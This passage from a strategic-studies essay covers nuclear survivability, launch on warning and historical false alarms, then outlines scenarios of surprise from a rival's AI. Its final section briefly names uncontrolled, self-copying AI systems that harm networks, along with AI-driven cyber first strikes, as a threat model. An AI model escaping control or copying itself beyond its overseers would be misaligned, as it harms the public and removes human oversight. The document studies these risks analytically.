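Mobility is harder on land. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) reviewed thirty ways to base a new land-based missile, including trucks, trains, tunnels and airships. Vehicles are easy to destroy, so they have to spread over a very large area, but the military would rather keep nuclear weapons away from the public. Trains add the risk of accidents and sabotage. The planned missile, the MX, was 71 feet long and weighed 192,000 pounds, which made it too large for ordinary roads.

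### The MX shell game

In 1979 the Carter administration chose a plan that combined most of these methods. The plan would hide 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The shelters would stand about a mile apart in groups of 23. Each group would have one missile and 22 decoys, and a large truck would shuffle them among the shelters. An attacker who did not know which shelter held the missile would have to attack all 23.

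The plan depended on decoys that no Soviet sensor could distinguish from a 96-ton missile. A decoy might even need the right amount and arrangement of metal to fool a metal detector. The Office of Technology Assessment counted dozens of such clues and thought some doubt would remain even after successful tests. If the Soviet Union had learned to tell missiles from decoys by satellite, it could have ignored 4,400 of the shelters.

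The system also had to be large enough to meet the Office of Technology Assessment's goal of 100 surviving missiles, which required 2,300 surviving shelters. The office assumed that 85 percent of Soviet warheads would destroy the shelter they were aimed at, so the system needed 2,300 shelters plus 0.85 of a shelter for each Soviet warhead.

| Soviet warheads aimed at MX | Shelters needed | Missiles | Cost, including ten years of full operation (1980 dollars) |
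|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $82.6 billion |

Building this many shelters would take years, so to be ready for 7,000 warheads in about 1990, the United States would have had to decide by 1983 or 1984 to speed up construction, probably before it knew what the Soviet Union would build. The shelters removed the need for tactical warning, but they made survival depend on forecasting Soviet weapons production several years ahead.

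### Who can afford to keep going?

Planners judge a race like this with a cost-exchange test, which compares what the defender pays to add a protected weapon with what the attacker pays to add the means of destroying it. If protection costs less, the attacker gains little by building more, but if it costs more, the attacker can stay ahead for as long as it is willing to spend. In Wohlstetter's example, a new bomber base cost at least ten times as much as the means of destroying it.

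The MX figures allow a rough comparison of the two sides' costs. Moving from the first row of the table to the second costs another $18.9 billion and offsets another 4,300 Soviet warheads, or about $4.4 million per warhead. The next step costs about $4 million per warhead. A Soviet missile with ten warheads would therefore have to cost at least $40 million to be as expensive to build as to offset. Bunn and Tsipis wrote that a ballistic missile often cost more than $10 million. That price is not specific to Soviet missiles and leaves out silos and crews, but it suggests that the attacker could have afforded the race more easily. The Soviet Union might also have divided the payload of its existing missiles into more, smaller warheads, which would have cost less than building new missiles.

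The MX shelters were good value only if a treaty capped the number of Soviet warheads. According to the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, the MX plan assumed that the unratified SALT II treaty would limit Soviet forces. Without that limit, the Soviet Union could have built enough weapons to neutralise the system.

Active defence was another way to make the attacker use more warheads. The US Army was developing LoADS, a small system of radar and interceptors that would sit in one shelter in each group and protect only the shelter with the missile. It needed to shoot down just one warhead. The attacker wouldn't know which shelter was protected, so it would have to send two warheads to each of the 23 shelters in the group. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that LoADS would cost $10 billion to $15 billion, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for enough new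 shelters to meet the 1990 threat. But the defence unit had to look identical to a missile or a decoy, and to work amid nuclear explosions. Deploying it would also have required the United States to amend or leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Submarines did better than shelters on this test because an attacker who cannot find a submarine gains nothing by adding missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a fleet of small submarines would cost about $39 billion, including operation until 2000, and expected no increase if the Soviet Union built more warheads.

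### What happened to the MX

Building the shelters could also have brought as many as 250,000 people to a thinly populated region and ruined thousands of square miles of rangeland. The Reagan administration wanted the missile but had doubts about the shelters. In March 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up a panel to review the options, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. President Reagan dropped the shelters that October and later proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos.

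This was a poor way to protect a missile with ten warheads, because putting more warheads in each silo would have made the silos more attractive targets without making them harder to destroy. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 77 of the 100 missiles, with their 770 warheads, even if the attack went rather badly. By contrast, an attacker adding a third warhead per Minuteman silo would use 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250.

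Congress eventually limited the deployment to 50 missiles. The Air Force began putting them into Minuteman silos in Wyoming in 1986 and had retired them all by 2005. Snyder writes that the United States "mostly resolved" the argument over silo vulnerability "by doing nothing", because vulnerable silos did not make the whole arsenal vulnerable.

### Which forces survive with no notice?

The Office of Technology Assessment compared several ways of basing the MX missile. The options differed greatly in how much warning they needed and how long they would last after an attack.

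| Basing for the MX | Notice needed | How long the force would last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shelters with decoys | None | Many months | The secret gets out, or Soviet warheads outnumber the shelters |
| Small submarines at sea | None | One to four months, or longer with resupply | A breakthrough in finding submarines |
| Aircraft on runway alert | Minutes | Five to eight hours, if no airfield survives | Late or missing warning |
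| Aircraft always in the air | None | A few hours, if no airfield survives | $80 billion to $100 billion for 150 missiles |
| Silos with prompt launch | Minutes, including time for a decision | Not at all | A false alarm or a slow decision |

Aircraft on runway alert could survive very well if they took off at once. But a missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive within 15 minutes, so a delay of only a few minutes would decide whether the force survived. Constant patrols would remove the need for warning, but they would cost about twice as much as the shelter plan and still leave the aircraft short of fuel within hours. The Office of Technology Assessment considered building thousands of extra airfields for the aircraft. A network of 4,600 airfields, 25 miles apart, would have covered the entire continental United States.

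The Department of Defense disliked any plan to scatter land-based missiles on warning of an attack. If the warning system failed, the missiles would be "sitting ducks" for a small number of warheads. An enemy could also set off a false alarm and attack the missiles after they had left their shelters. This weakness was unavoidable for bombers, but the department saw no reason to add it to land-based missiles as well.

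The same reasoning explains why the United States kept submarines and bombers as well as land-based missiles. Redundancy offers much less protection if the parts can fail from the same cause, so the department wanted any new system to survive in a different way from the others. No single Soviet advance could then defeat them all, and if one part became vulnerable, the others would give the country time to fix the problem. An MX missile carried by aircraft would have failed this standard, because an attack with late warning could have destroyed it along with the bombers.

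A mixed force also made an attack difficult to time. Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that only missiles from nearby submarines could reach the alert bombers before they took off, and those missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. The land-based missiles that could destroy silos took about half an hour to arrive. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the silo crews would have more than 15 minutes' notice from the explosions at the bomber bases. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, the bombers would have half an hour to escape. This protection depended on Soviet submarine missiles being inaccurate, and Bunn and Tsipis expected more accurate ones to weaken it.

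Lieber and Press (2016) argue that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, because both had too many weapons on too many kinds of delivery system for the guidance technology of the time. A first strike may therefore not have made sense in the 1980s even if missile silos were vulnerable. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 1978 that submarine missiles carried about half of all American strategic warheads, and that the United States could devastate the Soviet Union even after losing its land-based missiles.

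### Orders have to survive too

Surviving weapons deter an attack only if a leader with the authority to order their use also survives and can reach the forces. The order is short, so even a slow radio link could carry it.

An attacker may find it easier to destroy the command system than the weapons. The Minuteman field at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri had 150 silos but only 15 launch-control centres. The Department of Defense believed that the Soviet Union had built its large SS-9 missile to attack such centres. The Air Force responded with aircraft that could launch Minuteman missiles from their silos by radio, so destroying the centres would no longer be enough to prevent a launch.

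National leaders had a similar problem. In 1981 the military had fixed command centres in the Pentagon, at a rural site outside Washington, in Omaha and inside a mountain in Colorado. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that an enemy could destroy them early in a war. A modified Boeing 747 stood ready for the president, but the president had to reach it in time. Strategic Air Command therefore kept another command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air at all times, where it could survive an attack without warning, like a submarine at sea.

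The communication links between leaders and forces fail in different ways, so the military used several. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere can create an electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre over large parts of the United States, which could wreck unprotected electronics. It can also black out long-range shortwave radio for hours. Very low frequency radio still works and reaches submerged submarines, but its ground stations need huge antennas that an enemy can easily destroy. Aircraft trailing a long wire antenna can take over from them.

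Some communication links could return after the attack. Shortwave radio would recover within a few days as the upper atmosphere settled, and the Office of Technology Assessment suggested keeping spare communications satellites on missiles in silos to replace any the enemy destroyed. Restoring links this way takes time and needs equipment that survived the attack, so it suits submarines, which can wait for days, far better than aircraft, which would run out of fuel the same day.

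Someone must still be able to give the order if the president is dead. American law names a line of successors, but a successor has to know that the president has died, take over and prove their identity to the forces. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. British prime ministers write each missile submarine commander a letter to open if an attack has destroyed the government. These arrangements make it harder to prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders, but they also increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

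## Why not launch as soon as an attack is detected?

Shelters, submarines and spare command aircraft let a country wait until an attack is over before retaliating, but they cost tens of billions of dollars. A government could instead leave its missiles in ordinary silos and fire them while the enemy's warheads were in flight, so that the warheads hit empty silos. American officials argued about this strategy, called launch on warning, for decades, mostly in secret. Many thought it reckless, but the United States built the capability and has kept it.

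### What a quick launch offers

In the early 1970s the United States deployed Defense Support Program satellites, which detect the heat of missile exhaust. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles and showed where the missiles were heading. A Minuteman missile could leave its silo in much less time. In a study the National Security Archive later published, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas pointed out that Soviet accuracy would not matter if the silos were empty when the warheads arrived. A quick launch would also cost very little, because the satellites, missiles and crews were already in place, whereas the MX shelters would have cost more than $40 billion.

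A threat to launch on warning can deter even if leaders aren't sure they could launch in time, or don't intend to. Suppose an accurate attack on 1,000 silos would leave about 60 missiles. An attacker who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the missiles will be launched before they are hit must accept a one-in-four chance of facing all 1,000. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary and future secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make a strike on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. At a meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Minuteman missiles launched on warning could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted Moscow to stay unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy.

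Military planners had another reason to favour launching on warning. In 1968 Strategic Air Command worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields to stop the Minuteman missiles from taking off. Its planners thought launching on warning was the best military answer but considered it politically unacceptable.

In 1975, a RAND team led by Carl Builder wanted the United States to develop the technical ability to launch during an attack, so that no enemy could count on destroying the missiles in their silos. But it advised against announcing or relying on such a policy. The team did not think the survival of land-based missiles was important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

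### How many minutes would a president have?

Builder's team estimated that a Minuteman would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. With 25 minutes' notice, that leaves 18 minutes to check the alarm, find the president, hold a conference and decide. McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed four minutes to send and decode the order and 11 more for the crews to carry it out, which leaves ten minutes at most. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a leading critic of launch on warning, said crews needed no more than three minutes.

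An attack from submarines would leave far less time. In 1981 Pentagon analysts considered an attack that began with submarine missiles aimed at American command posts and communications. Leaders would have three and a half minutes from when the first missile left the water to the attack on the command system. The analysts found no combination of equipment and procedures that was fast enough, even with American forces already on full alert, and they rated the chance of an assured launch as "extremely low". Launching quickly therefore works best against a mass attack by land-based missiles and worst against this kind of submarine attack, which a careful Soviet planner would have preferred.

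A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that the ability to launch as soon as an attack was detected might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a substitute for better-protected missiles. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass within minutes to a successor who understood the warning systems and was ready to decide. The study also objected on principle: a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

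In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, learned that the new war plan included an option to launch under attack, and asked for it to be removed. Odom thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the missile fields were under attack. The targets made little sense either, because many of them were Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the president later ordered a larger attack, explosions from the first American warheads could destroy many of those that followed. Odom's advice had no effect. A few weeks later he had to report a Soviet attack to the White House himself, and it turned out to be a false alarm.

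### What failed in 1979 and 1980

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. According to Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, Odom soon called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

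The alarm came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that combined data from all the warning sensors. Its staff were running software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the live displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Some accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

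PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that commanders cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack. The computers that displayed the data were at fault, so officers could still check the sensors themselves. This check may not have worked immediately, since another National Security Archive collection reports that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

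Another false alarm occurred seven months later, on the night of 3 June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs that night from declassified accounts that do not always agree.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
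| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends its alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; the crews soon shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a conference; a display soon shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed |
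| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the conference to a higher level |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Investigators blamed a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a count of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the line was working. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. Engineers restored the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the displays showed about 2,000 missiles. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again, even though NORAD knew by then that the system was producing errors.

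Officers used sensor data to end these alarms too, but slowly. Those at Strategic Air Command had a separate display of data from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. On 3 June, NORAD gave the all-clear within three minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. Podvig sees no good reason for either of the Pentagon's conferences that night, and suspects that officers kept following their checklists because none included a way to say they didn't trust the display. He adds that the problem could be worse if the display came from an AI system, because a call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

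Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault, but assured him that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this was too confident. If the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, or relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

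### What failed in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) attributes the error to software that misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions. The satellite network had entered service only nine months earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

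Petrov had little hard evidence. He thought that an attack without warning was unlikely, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that a new system might well be wrong. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

Podvig thinks accounts of the false alarm exaggerate Petrov's role. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, and there is no evidence that officers there were preparing to act on it. At most, Soviet leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it technically possible to send a launch order. Under Soviet procedure, they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. If this account is right, the doctrine of riding out an attack protected the world that night at least as much as Petrov did. However, very few documents on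 Soviet incidents are available, and most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs and interviews.

The causes of these alarms had little in common, so fixing one would not have prevented the next. Another false alarm came in 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing a radar station to a visiting party official ran its computer in training mode, and every higher command centre received a false report of a Chinese attack. An army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

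### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in an ordinary year is 0.1 percent and the warning system would detect 95 percent of attacks. The chance of a correct alarm that year is 0.095 percent. If the chance of a serious false alarm is 10 percent a year, false alarms are about 105 times as likely as correct ones. An officer who sees an alarm and knows nothing else should put the chance of a real attack at about one in 106.

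In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 5 percent in a single month. If the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.83 percent a month, about 85 percent of alarms would be real.

| Situation | Chance of a real alarm | Chance of a false alarm | How often an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.095% | 10% | About 1 time in 106 |
| Crisis month, same false-alarm rate | 4.75% | 0.83% | 85% |
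| Crisis month, ten times as many false alarms | 4.75% | 8.3% | 36% |
| Ordinary year, and a second, independent system agrees | 0.09% | 0.01% | 90% |

A president who launched on the crisis alarm would still start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in seven. The same arithmetic applies to any irreversible act based on a rare warning, such as sabotaging a rival's AI project because of a reported breakthrough.

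The false-alarm rate of 10 percent may be generous. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD and the other command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches, fewer than 100 of which concerned a potential threat to North America. Computer and communication link failures happened two or three times a year and did not normally lead to a conference, but three of them led to alerts of American forces within a seven-month period.

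The last row of the table shows why planners wanted two kinds of sensor. It assumes that a second system would confirm 95 percent of the real attacks that the first detects, and would wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000. McDonnell Douglas called the chance of two different systems reporting the same false attack "infinitesimal", which is reasonable if the systems are independent. But in 1979 three command centres displayed the same false attack because they all received the same bad data, so their agreement was no stronger evidence of an attack than a single display would have been.

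A crisis is also likely to produce more false alarms. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and bring more equipment into use, which gives the sensors more to detect and misread. Crews are tired, and commanders may tell them to report weaker signals. One side's alert can look to the other like preparation for an attack. If this makes false alarms ten times as common, an alarm during the crisis month is more likely to be false than true.

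At the same time, officers who have spent a week expecting war lose one of their best reasons for doubting an alarm. Petrov distrusted his partly because a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the American scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the superpowers.

### The fear that the other side will strike first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a danger he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because the other might shoot first, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

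A payoff table shows how this depends on the forces. Its numbers are one country's losses on an arbitrary scale, and the opponent faces the same choices and losses.

| Choice | Opponent waits | Opponent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Strike, when forces on both sides are vulnerable | −20 | −60 |
| Strike, when forces on both sides can survive | −90 | −95 |

Peace is the best outcome in every case. But when forces are vulnerable, striking first destroys most of the weapons that could retaliate, so the attacker loses only 20. If *q* is the chance that the opponent will strike, the expected loss is 100*q* from waiting and 20 + 40*q* from striking, so striking looks better once *q* exceeds one-third. When forces can survive, the expected loss from striking rises to 90 + 5*q*, and striking looks better only once *q* exceeds about 95 percent.

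A false alarm is dangerous in this model because it raises *q*. The crisis alarm above, which has an 85 percent chance of being real, would push a country with vulnerable forces well past its threshold, but not a country with survivable ones. The opponent can work this out too, and may strike because it expects its rival to panic.

Supporters of launch on warning could reply that it helps here, since an attacker gains little by striking silos that will be empty. This is true if both governments trust the system to work, but Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, explains why they might not. Commanders trained for a prompt launch will know how little time they would have. In a crisis they may doubt that they could launch under attack and conclude that they have to strike first. Davis, a RAND analyst, also doubted that leaders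 would decide by neat calculation, as in a payoff table. He expected desperation and fatalism to matter more, and listed the belief that total war is inevitable and imminent among the most dangerous ideas a leader could have.

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, had warned in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that the easiest way to strain an enemy unintentionally was "to have a force which looks 'trigger-happy'". John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010) collects the relevant passages. Kahn wrote that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed its leaders might attack if they thought they were preempting an American attack. A vulnerable force that relied on speed would both tempt and frighten them into striking. Kahn therefore opposed relying on quick reaction alone, though he didn't object to it as one protection among several.

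Kahn sometimes asked people to choose between two nuclear forces. One was invulnerable but carried a one percent risk of starting a war by accident. The other was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most preferred the second. Launch on warning has both weaknesses, because a clever attack can defeat it and a false alarm can set it off.

### Launching what can still turn back

Bombers let the United States act on a doubtful warning without starting a war. Under positive control, they flew towards the Soviet Union as far as a holding point. According to a 1958 news report that Kahn cited, they could continue only on "additional, unequivocal orders" from the president.

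As the first intercontinental missiles were entering service, National Security Council analysts thought it "questionable" that the United States would ever launch missiles solely on information from a warning system, since nobody could recall them. With bombers, the government could choose its response to fit the evidence. The crews could board, start their engines, take off or fly to the holding point. Each step would save more aircraft if the warning was real, and a false alarm would waste only fuel and effort. In June 1980 a broken chip caused two false warnings, and both times Strategic Air Command crews boarded their bombers and started the engines. If the command had launched missiles on the same evidence, it could not have called them back.

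Reversible steps still carry risks. Crews who respond to many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. A Senate report on the 1980 alarms also warned that an enemy could feed "stray and erroneous data" into the warning system. The opponent may also detect the bombers. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own alert, which American systems would then detect. An American official could only reply, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter after the 1979 alarm that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

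The Soviet preliminary command applied some of the same logic to missiles. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made it possible to send one without launching any missiles, so leaders could still decide not to retaliate. This kept the decision open for a few more minutes. It did not move the missiles out of danger, so the Soviet Union still had to build silos that could survive an attack.

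### What American forces practised

American officials often denied that they intended to launch on warning. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never do so while he was secretary of defense and John F. Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said he hoped no administration would ever adopt the strategy. The veteran official Paul Nitze called it contrary to American policy and "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis.

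Missile crews were preparing to launch on warning anyway. Blair recalled that he practised it about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and that the whole force and its command system were "geared to this timing". Blair strongly opposed the practice, but official records support his main point. The war plan in effect from 1 October 1979 included a launch-under-attack option for the Minuteman force, and planners added bombers and submarine missiles to that option during the 1980s.

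In a 1981 directive on nuclear weapons, President Reagan ordered that the United States not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners remain very uncertain about how it would respond. Bombers, which could turn back, had to be ready to take off as soon as warning arrived.

Weak command systems help explain the gap between doctrine and practice. The Pentagon's studies gave the government little reason to expect its leaders and communications to survive an attack. Officers who expected to lose contact with the president would naturally train to launch before that happened. The 1981 study found that the same weakness made a successful quick launch unlikely, but a commander might still have preferred a poor chance of launching in time to a poor chance of receiving an order later.

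Later presidents criticised this posture but kept the missiles on alert. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that missiles on high alert might be fired by accident or without authority. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 said that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand an initial strike. About 400 Minuteman III missiles remain in silos, ready to fire within minutes of an order.

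### Perimeter and Russia's policy

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack. One reason was geography, since Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough and satellites would not have added much decision time. The planners also needed only a small part of the force to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

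The launch order also had to survive the attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that used special missiles to broadcast launch orders directly to the silos if the normal chain of command had broken down. A reserve command post could use it only after the leadership had issued a preliminary command. The post's officers also had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that they had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

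Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand" and describe as an automatic doomsday machine, still required someone in the chain of command to judge the situation. Podvig found that Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and never operated. In one respect the system made war by mistake less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate if they died did not have to launch on an uncertain alarm. But in the worst case, it left the decision to a few officers in a bunker who might know very little about what had happened.

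Russia seems to maintain something similar. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists three Sirena-M missiles, in service since 2022, that carry a command-and-control module. A quick launch might tempt Russian planners because, according to the same table, about half of the warheads on Russia's land-based missiles are in some 126 silos. Forty old SS-18 missiles account for 400 of those warheads.

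In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack, with missiles that could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Blair argued that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and Russian policy. Podvig disagrees and believes the Soviet Union would still have waited for the first explosions. Russia's published doctrine now explicitly includes launch on warning. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, as Reagan's directive was, and that Russian procedures have probably changed little.

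Russia would be taking a large risk if it did depend on warning. In December 2025, Podvig estimated in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one of Russia's early-warning satellites was working, but he became less sure of this a few weeks later. His website's *Early warning* page lists four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Four might be enough to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

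### China changes course

For decades China relied on a small force that would retaliate after an attack. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it long stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. But a small force in known silos became easier to destroy as American weapons grew more accurate. China has built more than 300 new silos in three fields, along with early-warning satellites and large radars.

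The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military refer to the new approach as "early warning counterstrike", a Chinese term for launch on warning. In the December 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles. Peacetime readiness is harder to judge from outside. A country can also build the equipment for a quick launch without deciding to depend on it, as the United States did in the 1970s.

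China can argue that launching on warning is consistent with its no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would have fired first. But if the alarm were false, China's launch would be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war.

By 2026, the United States could launch on warning but said it did not rely on doing so. Russia had written launch on warning into its doctrine despite a weak satellite network, and China was acquiring the capability. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, proposed that the American and Russian presidents jointly give up launch on warning and stop practising it in exercises. Neither government would have to give it up alone, but each would find it hard to verify what the other's crews were training to do.

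## What would a surprise from a rival's AI look like, and what would have to survive it?

Nuclear planners argued about how to respond to an attack, but they agreed on roughly what one would look like. A surprise from AI could take at least four forms, one of which involves no attack. A country could prepare well for one and still be helpless against another.

| Case | Main targets or losses | Notice that might exist | What has to keep working | What recovery means |
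|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offensive using an undisclosed capability | Military networks, ports, power, water, widely shared software | Political tension, but perhaps no sign of the capability | Military command, the means to reply, essential services | Removing the intruder and restoring data that people can trust |
| Preventive attack on a country's AI industry | Data centres, chips and their power supply | A rival's threats and visible fear of being overtaken | Enough AI for cyber defence and other vital work | Reloading saved models, then replacing hardware |
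| Fast shift in economic and military power, with no attack | Relative wealth, jobs, alliances, the military balance | Months or years of ambiguous signs | Government revenue, public consent, the ability to adopt AI | Catching up, or adjusting to a weaker position |
| Harm by AI systems that no state controls | Whatever networks the systems can reach | Perhaps none until damage appears or the developer reports it | Communications, manual controls, contact with other governments | Finding and removing every copy, then rebuilding |

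The cases can overlap. A cyber offensive might include an attack on data centres. Officials who see power stations fail may not know whether a rival state or a runaway AI system is responsible.

### Studying an attack that has not happened

No country has suffered a full-scale version of any of these cases, so much of the evidence comes from role-play. RAND's usual format, "The Day After", is older than the debate about AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to a cyber crisis. Between January and June 1995 they ran an imaginary conflict between Iran and the United States six times, revising it as they went.

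*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI version of the exercise works. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and many of the groups play the president's senior security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record what the players wanted to know, what capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished somebody had already written. RAND has used the format for several different AI crises.

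A game like this can expose a missing plan even if its scenario is unlikely. For example, experienced officials may agree to shut down a class of machines, then find that nobody in the room knows who could do it. But the game can't show how likely the scenario is or that such an attack would work, because its designers chose the scenario and wrote the attack's success into the players' briefing.

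Players in the 1995 exercise faced cyberattacks as a strategic threat, but three decades later Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, found that publicly known cyber operations had largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objected to a "well-worn script" in American cyber policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics and only the aftermath can move Washington to act. He was responding to news that AI companies were rehearsing for a major attack they expected within 6 to 12 months, and he complained that the media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat.

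This is a good reason not to cite a game as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to RAND's stated purpose of finding out what officials would need in a crisis. RAND's researchers also say they need many more runs of each scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

### A cyber offensive using an undisclosed capability

When Mitre warned senators of a "splendid first cyber strike", he was drawing on a paper he wrote a month earlier with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The phrase adapts the Cold War term "splendid first strike", which meant an attack that completely disarms an opponent. In Mitre and Predd's (2025) version, an AI system becomes so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that its owner can completely disable a retaliatory cyberstrike.

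A country that wants to retaliate in kind needs working computers, skilled operators and a way to give them orders. It also needs to know of a flaw in the enemy's software, and usually needs a route into the enemy's networks that it prepared in advance. An attacker could attack the computers and communications directly. It could also remove the flaws and routes without touching the victim's systems, by using the same AI to repair its own software and search its own networks for intruders. The victim might not discover this until it tried to retaliate.

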